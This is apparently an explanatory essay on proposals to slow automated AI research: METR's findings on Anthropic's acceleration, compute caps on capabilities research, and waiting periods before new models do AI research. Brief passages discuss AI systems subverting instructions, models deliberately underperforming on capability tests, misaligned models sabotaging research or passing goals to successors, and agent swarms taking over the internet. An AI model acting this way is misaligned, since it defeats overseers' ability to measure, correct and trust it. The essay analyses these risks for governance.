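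Anthropic first responded on the day METR published, in a post by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reproduces the post. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research, although it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

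McCandlish's second reason is somewhat persuasive, because if METR is right about the danger, publishing the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace could increase it. But the same argument would justify hiding the evidence whenever a threshold on automated research mattered most. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, so outsiders cannot easily tell which redactions were for safety.

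The more important answer came in the filings for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. In the first, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, citing its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not observations of current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

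The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed on expectation alone. The rule makes sense because a benchmark score arrives only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for a clear trend would always act late. But nobody outside Anthropic can check an expectation without seeing the forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

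The setting may also have affected the wording. Investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had a reason to declare the threshold met even in a borderline case. Some investors may also welcome the news that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed.

### Why other measurements show less, or more

People outside the AI companies had seen much less evidence of a doubling. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Epoch AI, whose public index combines 37 benchmarks, believes a faster trend began in early 2024. Outside estimates put Anthropic's Mythos model on that trend, and Epoch's index still showed no further acceleration in August.

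Part of the explanation is that Epoch can plot only models it can test. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, and Rodriguez describes all three as better than anything the public has seen. Mowshowitz thinks that, with these models included, one can no longer hold that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, though someone looking only at public models still could.

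The two indices also measure different things. Epoch's trend follows the best models from any developer, while METR's main estimate follows only Anthropic's. Anthropic could speed up by catching up with other developers, even if the frontier moved no faster, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this. Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests link it to Epoch's public data, so a point on one scale is not equivalent to a point on the other.

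The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, but this doesn't mean that the pace of research doubled. If a researcher's job consisted only of such tasks, and each one the agents completed took no human time, the researcher would finish in 77 percent of the time with the March agents, a speed-up of 1.3. With the October agents, the speed-up would be 1.85. Real research also includes longer tasks, waiting for experiments and checking the agents' work, which would lower these figures. However, agents could also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

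Anthropic also has a measure of this kind, the R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. It estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, expects Claude to lead most of the research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index measures who does the work, which may change long before the pace of progress does. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without speeding up the company's progress if that quarter was easy or if people used the time they saved to check Claude's work.

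These figures can all be true at once. OpenAI's agents can succeed at twice as many tasks, and Anthropic's staff can feel 12 times as productive, while Anthropic's models improve twice as fast and the public frontier stays on its old trend. But if a government wrote "twice the earlier pace" into a guideline without specifying whose models and which measure, each company could choose the figure that suited it.

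### Measurements that would settle more

Several of these disputes come from missing data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics that could supply it, and recommends using them together because none tracks automation reliably by itself.

Randomised trials comparing human and AI work on research tasks would give the most direct evidence of how much AI contributes. They would be much more reliable than a Slack poll but, according to the paper, take significantly more effort than surveys. Easier measures could also help. Researcher headcount and the division of compute between activities would show whether a company sped up because it hired people or ran more experiments. If AI were replacing staff, the capital share of research spending (the part that goes to things like chips instead of wages) should rise. Records of how researchers spend their time could show whether they had moved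 from writing code to reviewing it.

Other metrics track the "oversight gap", which a speed threshold doesn't measure. The paper defines this gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or narrow it by freeing people to review. To track the gap, companies could record how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has, and how often it tries to subvert its instructions. They could also recheck past work to see how many errors their reviewers missed. According to the paper, it would be especially worrying if AI took on more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common.

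A company could be dangerous by these oversight metrics at 1.5 times the old pace, or reasonably safe at 2.5 times. If the main worry about automated research is that people will lose track of it, the metrics measure the danger more directly than a slope ratio does. But they are harder to turn into a single number, which may be why companies have preferred thresholds based on speed and ability.

The paper also makes a recommendation that would partly address the redactions. It proposes that governments set up confidential reporting for the sensitive metrics, including subversion incidents and how companies divide their compute, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Officials could then check a company's claims without revealing its methods to rivals. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

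### What Anthropic has to do now

The policy sets out what Anthropic plans to have in place by the time it crosses the threshold, but crossing it does not oblige the company to slow down. Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic would record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. It aims for its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic is to describe its progress in risk reports, which are subject to outside review.

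These plans address real dangers, especially theft and sabotage, but they do not limit the speed of research. Anthropic has separately tried a 14-day wait for new models and delayed a training run. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leading companies are closely matched, so this condition may rarely allow a pause. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the Institute for Progress's fourth criterion, which is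 to avoid putting the more careful company at a disadvantage.

The change makes the threshold a weaker limit, but it may have made Anthropic more honest about whether it has crossed it. Under the old pledge, a company that declared a threshold met before its safeguards were ready would have had to stop, so it had a strong reason to conclude that it had not met the threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic could say that it had crossed the threshold, on uncertain evidence and before any released model had clearly done so, because saying so had few consequences for it. If a government attached a compulsory limit to the same threshold, a company with a measured speed-up of 1.97 would have a strong reason to dispute the baseline.

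## Capping the share of compute spent on capabilities research

A compute cap limits the share of its chips that a company may use for capabilities research. It relies on companies knowing fairly well what their chips are doing, even if they can argue at length about how fast their models are improving. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has published two versions of the idea. In August 2026 it proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research. In November Larsen and Dean, writing for the same group, proposed an upper limit on capabilities research and described how a company could prove it was complying.

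### A minimum for customers and for safety

The August version, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would require a frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results it publishes. These figures, which are examples, leave at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, which starts with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research, would have to cut this research almost thirteenfold and find customers for nearly four times as much compute.

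A high enough minimum share of compute for customers would slow research by itself. The group adds the safety minimum because some safety research needs a lot of compute, for experiments or for running AI systems that monitor others. A customer minimum of 100 percent would amount to a pause, since the company would have to leave idle any chips its customers did not need. The group would use that only as a stopgap until the government was ready to allow some training again.

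The group is confident that strict limits would be good once a company reaches the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which it would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. In August, the team's median forecasts for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought strict limits would already be clearly good, while others expected little or no benefit from starting so early. They all wanted to try a mild version immediately, such as a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

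Auditors with roughly the same access as an employee would check where the compute went. The government would also test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress was faster or slower than it wanted. A company would therefore have a reason to make its models do badly on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it had trained models to do badly.

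### Why publish the safety research

A rule that reserves compute for safety normally requires someone to decide what counts as safety research, which is often unclear. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, but also makes it a better product. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be mixed in this way, and a regulator would know much less about it than the company does.

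If the company has to publish the results and code from its safety compute, nobody has to decide whether each experiment counts as safety or capabilities research. The company can use this compute however it likes, but if it used it to find a better training method, it would be paying for experiments that also help its competitors. It would do better to run them on the 5 percent of compute whose results it can keep secret. Auditors mainly have to check that the company has published the work, and outsiders can read it and notice obvious abuse.

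The deterrent may be weaker for the company with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* finds that more efficient training lets more developers reach a given level of performance, but also lets each developer reach a higher level. The largest investors in compute may therefore keep their advantage. One of them could publish a better training method and still gain more from it than smaller rivals would.

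Publication also makes some safety research less useful. A company will not want to run safety experiments on its newest code and algorithms if the results would reveal them, so it may study older or simplified systems instead. A monitor that works on those may fail on the model the company uses. To limit this problem, the AI Futures Project would allow redactions that auditors approve in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask for more redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company still published any progress in capabilities. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise towards 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

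Anyone can read published research, including developers in China, so the group would not make US companies publish all their research without an international agreement. It also considers an alternative without publication, in which auditors confirm that the compute goes to safety and estimate how much any capabilities insights would improve the company's best models. This alternative requires the kind of judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

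### Accounting for every chip

In their November proposal, Larsen and Dean argue that any policy that slows AI development has to reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make companies use their inputs less efficiently, for example by banning models that reason in a form people cannot read. Under either kind of policy, a company could cheat by doing the forbidden work on chips it does not report, so the proposal begins with companies accounting for all their compute, in what Larsen and Dean call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

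The company starts by logging every workload in a database. Each entry lists the chip-hours used and, depending on the type of work, details such as the user, chip type, time, model and data. For some work, it also includes a transcript or a note of whether the output feeds into training.

The company then converts the compute from its different chips into one unit, such as an hour on an Nvidia H100. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s serving customers and 50,000 newer chips doing research, and each newer chip does the work of two H100s. Research uses a third of the chips but half of the compute, so a company that counted only chips could hide a lot of research on its best hardware.

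The unit for measuring compute is open to dispute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a separate proposal for limiting research compute, recommends counting the calculations performed instead of chip-hours, because chip-hours are easier to manipulate. But chips that generate text often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so counting calculations would understate the share of chip time used by research that consists largely of generating text. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities like this could create loopholes in rules based on compute.

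Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This includes training stronger models, experimenting with algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. They admit there are many edge cases, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as a company cannot use its non-capabilities compute to greatly improve capabilities.

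The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, chips that are down and new ones not yet in use. The estimate matters because Larsen and Dean's example gives each use as a share of all chips, including idle ones. If the cap worked the same way, a company could raise its research allowance by buying chips and leaving them switched off.

Finally, the company publishes the shares and an independent auditor verifies them. The example shows the accounts before and after a reallocation:

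| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (checks for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100, presumably because of rounding. About 70 percent of the freed compute goes to customers, and the rest goes to misuse checks and non-capabilities research. The company in the example would still exceed a 15 percent cap, since it spends 19 percent of its compute on capabilities research even after the cut.

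The November version has to separate safety research from capabilities research, which the August version avoided. Larsen and Dean draw the line so strictly that safety research that also improves a model would compete with training runs for the same 15 percent, and companies might drop it. Casper and colleagues want accounting standards to avoid discouraging responsible work of this kind. One solution, borrowed from the August version, would be to exempt mixed research if the company publishes it.

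Before any cap exists, the disclosures could also let a company prove to its competitors that it had slowed down voluntarily, and lawmakers could later build on a system that companies had already tested. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

### Where the estimate of a year comes from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use it to set up a more lasting arrangement.

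The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts with its own computer model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides the automation of research into three stages. The first stage ends when the Automated Coder arrives. To estimate that date, the model extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, adjusting for changes in compute and labour and for AI's help with research.

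In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all of the research. The third stage is full RSI, which can keep accelerating if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations AI reaches superintelligence within months of full automation, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls until the company gets more compute.

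In all three stages, experiments have to wait for chips, no matter how fast AI writes the code. A cap would therefore limit an input that money and AI labour cannot easily replace.

Only some of the model's numbers are based on data, and its authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out the possibility that companies with plenty of AI labour might switch to research that needs fewer experiments. A cap would give them a strong reason to do so, and the delay could then be shorter than a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, does not trust it very much on when the milestones will arrive, and trusts it less on how fast an explosion would go.

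The date of the Automated Coder is also very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for being too sensitive to one number, which describes whether each doubling of task length is easier or harder than the last. Changing that number could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. If the later date were right, a cap in 2027 would slow research decades before the explosion it was meant to delay.

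In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. If he is right, the cap would hold back a lot of ordinary progress to prevent something that would not happen anyway. He says that he could be wrong and that the data need to improve. Compute disclosures would help improve them even without a cap.

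### What happens to a fixed share when the total grows

Cutting the share of compute spent on capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent reduces that compute by a factor of 64/15, or about 4.3. If the company's total compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, its research compute returns to its level before the cap *t* years after the cap begins, where 2.5^*t* = 64/15. This gives *t* = ln(64/15)/ln(2.5), or about 1.58 years (19 months).

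The table starts with 100 units of compute in January 2027. The last column shows a different rule, which would freeze research compute at its first capped level.

| January | Total compute | Research at 64% | Research at 15% | Research frozen at 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 64 | 15 | 15 |
| 2028 | 250 | 160 | 38 | 15 |
| 2029 | 625 | 400 | 94 | 15 |

The share cap keeps the company's research compute 19 months behind where it would otherwise be. It still has an effect after 19 months, because without it the company would have had far more research compute by then. The cap plausibly delays an explosion by less than 19 months, since the company keeps its existing models, algorithms and staff. ChinaTalk adds that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so giving up a big share of compute reduces capability less than people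 might expect.

A fixed share lowers research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which the length of tasks AI can do grows more slowly in proportion to any slowdown in compute growth. By that reasoning, a fixed share would eventually delay progress by a constant amount, and progress would stay slow only if research compute grew more slowly. To hold research compute at the table's 15 units, the government would have to cut the share from 15 percent to 6 percent after one year and to 2.4 percent after two.

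*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours an absolute limit on each company's research compute. Companies just below the limit would pay a tax that became steeper as they approached it. The government could raise the limit gradually, so research would not have to stay frozen.

An absolute limit allows a larger jump in research compute when it ends than a share cap does. If the government lifted the share cap in January 2029 and the company went back to 64 percent, its research compute would jump from 94 to 400 units, a factor of 4.3. Under the absolute limit, it would jump from 15 to 400, a factor of almost 27. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar objection to the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China. That plan would hold back software progress while the countries built up huge amounts of compute,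 which would dramatically speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down. Under a domestic cap, most of the extra chips would be serving customers, but a company could quickly reassign many of them to research.

### Ways around the cap

A company could disguise research compute as compute used to serve customers. It could sell access to another firm, which would use the model to generate and grade training data and then sell the data back. It could also train on its ordinary customers' conversations. In the August version, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. In the November version, customer compute that feeds back into training is instead reported separately. This rule is less strict and easier for companies to accept, but auditors have to trace where the data went.

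Companies could also generate training data before the cap starts and use it afterwards. The AI Futures Project admits that this is a weakness even of a full pause. Under a 15 percent cap, the advantage would be limited because training on the stored data would still use capped compute and the data would become outdated. The advantage would be larger if the government announced the cap long in advance.

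Efficiency gains are harder to stop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5. At that rate, a company could make up for a 4.3-fold cut in about 14 months without adding any chips, or in about eight months if its compute also grew 2.5 times a year. It would probably take longer than this, because the cap would reduce the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But rivals and universities would keep publishing better algorithms, and human engineers would keep making models more efficient. The August version addresses this by lowering the research share if tests show that models are improving too quickly.

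Some compute belongs in more than one category. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes how inference can be part of training inside a company. A model might spend a long time working out good answers, and its successor could then learn to produce them directly. Repeating this could become a form of recursive self-improvement, even though each round consists largely of inference. An auditor therefore learns little from the label "inference" unless the records also show how the output was used.

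*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests counting any compute the company controls if the output helps its research in some way. This would normally exclude the finance department's use of AI. Auditors could roughly check the amount by subtracting customer inference from the company's total compute, but that fails if the company has labelled research as customer inference. The paper therefore proposes a separate limit on individual training runs, which are harder to disguise. It also suggests treating related firms as one company, so that a company couldn't get a second allowance by splitting in two.

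A cap on only the leading companies also lets others catch up. This could increase some risks, because more developers would reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time. For agreements between states, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that checking only the total shares of compute used for training and inference would be enough.

### Who could impose a cap

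The AI Futures Project wrote in August that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. A commenter on the post replied that no federal statute mentions compute allocation. The Defense Production Act gives the president some power over industry, but the commenter argued that it is meant to make factories produce more, and that courts would probably resist using it to make data centres do less. The commenter expected an enforceable rule to take four to six years. Another commenter pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. So a cap could probably come quickly only after a disaster.

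The January 2027 date in Larsen and Dean's November estimate is unrealistic. They published the estimate six weeks before that date, when no federal bill contained a compute cap. A company could still adopt a cap voluntarily, but it would risk losing ground to its rivals. Companies that agreed on a cap with each other could face antitrust lawsuits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, so the companies would need the government's involvement and possibly a new exemption.

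Voluntary audits have a similar weakness. Another commenter noted that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it if an audit threatened to limit training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have access by law. A compute cap would need a comparable law, even if companies started the disclosures on their own.

The government could not easily use a cap to punish a company it disliked, because the same percentage would apply to every company. The AI Futures Project thinks that officials could still take bribes to ignore violations, but that bribery would be easier to detect than bias in a subjective assessment of risk.

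### Time gained too early

The AI Futures Project says that even if every company complied, capping capabilities research at a constant share of compute would add most of its extra time while models were still relatively weak. The same proportional slowdown adds less time as progress gets faster. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a cap makes every stage of progress take three times as long. An early stage that would have taken 12 months takes 36, which adds two years. A later stage that would have taken two months takes six, which adds four months.

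The group would rather have the extra time late, when moving too fast is most dangerous and stronger models can help with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls the period when preparation does the most good the "critical window". A slowdown that ended before this period could even shorten the window, because the company would then use its accumulated chips and better algorithms all at once.

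Starting early still has advantages. The AI Futures Project points out that if the government waits for the Automated Coder, it may change its mind, or recognise the milestone only after companies have passed more dangerous ones. More time at lower capability levels also lets companies improve their security before they build anything more dangerous that could be stolen. Officials and auditors would gain experience too, though a mild trial could give them much of it without a strict cap.

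The government could instead tighten the cap as models improved, but then it would have to measure their capabilities, and companies would again have a reason to dispute the measurements. The group's other option, a minimum age for any model that does AI research, would shift more of the slowdown to the later stages without changing the rule.

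## Waiting periods before a new model may do AI research

A waiting period limits which models a company may use for AI research, but not how much compute it may use. After training a new frontier model, the company must wait a fixed time before using it to improve later models. In the meantime, it can continue its research with older models. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a minimum age of nine months. On 30 November, Dario Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and announced that Anthropic would try 14 days on its own.

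### A minimum age of nine months

In the AI Futures Project's version, a model may conduct or assist with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The cutoff moves forward every day, so researchers still get better tools, but later. On 30 November 2026, the cutoff would have been the end of February. According to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic could therefore probably have used Mythos for AI research on that date, but presumably none of the models it released in the autumn.

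The group also considered a freeze, which would ban models above a fixed capability level from doing AI research. A freeze becomes stricter as companies learn to build better models, and the group thinks a single country could adopt one only if the level were set fairly high.

Besides slowing research, a minimum age delays the point at which a model with the wrong goals could sabotage research or pass those goals on to its successor. Companies now seem to use their best models internally before releasing them. Under a nine-month rule, customers would normally have had a model for some time before it did any AI research, and they might notice faults the company had missed. A wait of two or three months would often be too short for this, because some models stay inside the company for about that long.

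### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. Amodei believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

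Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and they spent it on alignment, he believes the risk would fall greatly.

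The September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately.

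Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns these ideas into an outline for legislation. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and can be very small if they choose well. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. He also asks whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant country joined it, which would remove the first objection.

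Amodei's outline has five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full RSI, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
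5. Government would pace the frontier as a whole, for which Amodei favours blocking models that become much more capable without becoming safer.

The waiting period is a proposal for the fourth principle. Amodei sees recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a broad spectrum (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At one end, AI already makes chip calculations more efficient and writes code to filter data. At the other end is full RSI, which he calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". The law needs to draw a line between them. A waiting period draws it by the model's age, so a model that is old enough may do any kind of AI research.

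Amodei would set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency increase it substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running out of control. The wait would also give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Tech Trenches contrasts them with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October. The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would also have let the government ask a judge to stop a model only over an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than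 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic said soon after the leak that it would revise the part about state laws. Amodei's essay names no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit.

### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work are exempt. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

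Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Amodei said no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

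Anthropic had already told investors about the pretraining delay in its stock-market filing of 26 October, which mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify either the delay or the 14 days, because Anthropic is the only source for the original start date and decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. The blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so some delay probably did happen. There is no comparable evidence yet for the 14 days. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety, but according to Tech Trenches it does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model did.

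### Why the effect depends on how fast progress is

As a simplified example, suppose a company has just finished a model, and building each further model takes six months at the company's present research speed. Each new model doubles that speed once researchers start using it. Without a waiting period, the next model takes three months, the one after it a month and a half, and so on.

Now add a three-month wait. For the first three months, the company works at its old speed and does half of the work on the next model. It can then use the model it has just finished, and does the other half in a month and a half. The first step therefore takes 4.5 months instead of 3. The same reasoning gives the later steps:

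| Generation | Months without a wait | Months with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Total | about 5.6 | 10.5 |

The wait almost doubles the total time. But if each new model adds only 10 percent to research speed, the first step takes about 5.73 months with the wait instead of 5.45, or 5 percent longer. All four steps take 20.1 months instead of 19.

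During a waiting period, the company can still do research with the old model, so it loses only the extra speed the new one would have provided. Let *w* be the length of the wait and *g* the factor by which the new model speeds up research. The new model would have done the same work in *w*/*g*, so the wait lengthens the step to the next model by *w*(1 − 1/*g*), provided the old model cannot finish the whole step during the wait. When *g* is 2, the delay is half of the waiting period. When *g* is 1.1, it is about 9 percent. People who doubt that progress will explode might accept the rule because they expect *g* to be small, and therefore the delay to be short.

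Without a wait, the steps in the doubling example become so short that any number of generations would fit into six months. No real company could do that, because training runs and experiments take time however clever the researchers are, but the example shows the kind of runaway progress that worries Amodei. With a three-month wait, research during any three months can use only the models that existed when those months began, which limits research speed for the whole period. The limit then rises quickly. By the end of the fourth generation the company works at eight times its original speed, and three months later it would reach 32 times.

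### How much time a wait would gain

The published estimates all use the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. The superintelligence figures below come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), the compute cap figure comes from Larsen and Dean, and the rest come from Lifland.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
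| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15 percent compute cap | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

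Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the 60-to-90-day wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law is very unlikely to take effect that soon, and a real rule might exempt small improvements, so the actual delay would probably be shorter. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised.

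A waiting period can delay a distant milestone by more than its length because it applies again to each new model. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays the milestone by about 2.1 days. They explain that the added delay is still small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Gould and Bostock compare this with Amodei's goal of an extra year or two. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. Gaining a full year would take a wait of about 174 days if each day of waiting kept adding 2.1 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because a 14-day wait adds 2.6 days per day of waiting and the gain per day seems to fall as waits get longer. The agency in Amodei's plan could extend the wait that far, but his starting figure would add much less time than he says would greatly reduce the risk.

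Amodei has a reason not to ask for a much longer delay. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's September argument that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within that lead, but a delay of a year or two would not, unless China slowed down as well.

The pretraining delay has only a tiny effect in Lifland's model. Anthropic did not stop its research during those six weeks, so it can presumably start the run in January with better methods. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect, but he doesn't suggest that it is anywhere near six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that judgement concerns the commercial effect, since Anthropic's next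 product may well arrive six weeks late and lose sales.

All of these numbers depend on the underlying model. In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) changed that model to reflect his view that AI will be slow to learn whether a measured gain is useful in practice, because such judgements are hard to check. This one assumption moves the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts in nearly all white-collar work from July 2027 to February 2029. That is a shift of 19 months, several times as much as a 60-to-90-day wait would cause. If July 2027 is about right, a law that took effect in the summer would miss most of the progress it was meant to slow, whereas Bodkin's date would leave Congress two years to act.

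### Waiting periods compared with compute caps

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, published six days before Amodei's essay, Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026) tentatively conclude that, on the merits, compute caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. The difference is small enough that they would support whichever is clearly more feasible. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two.

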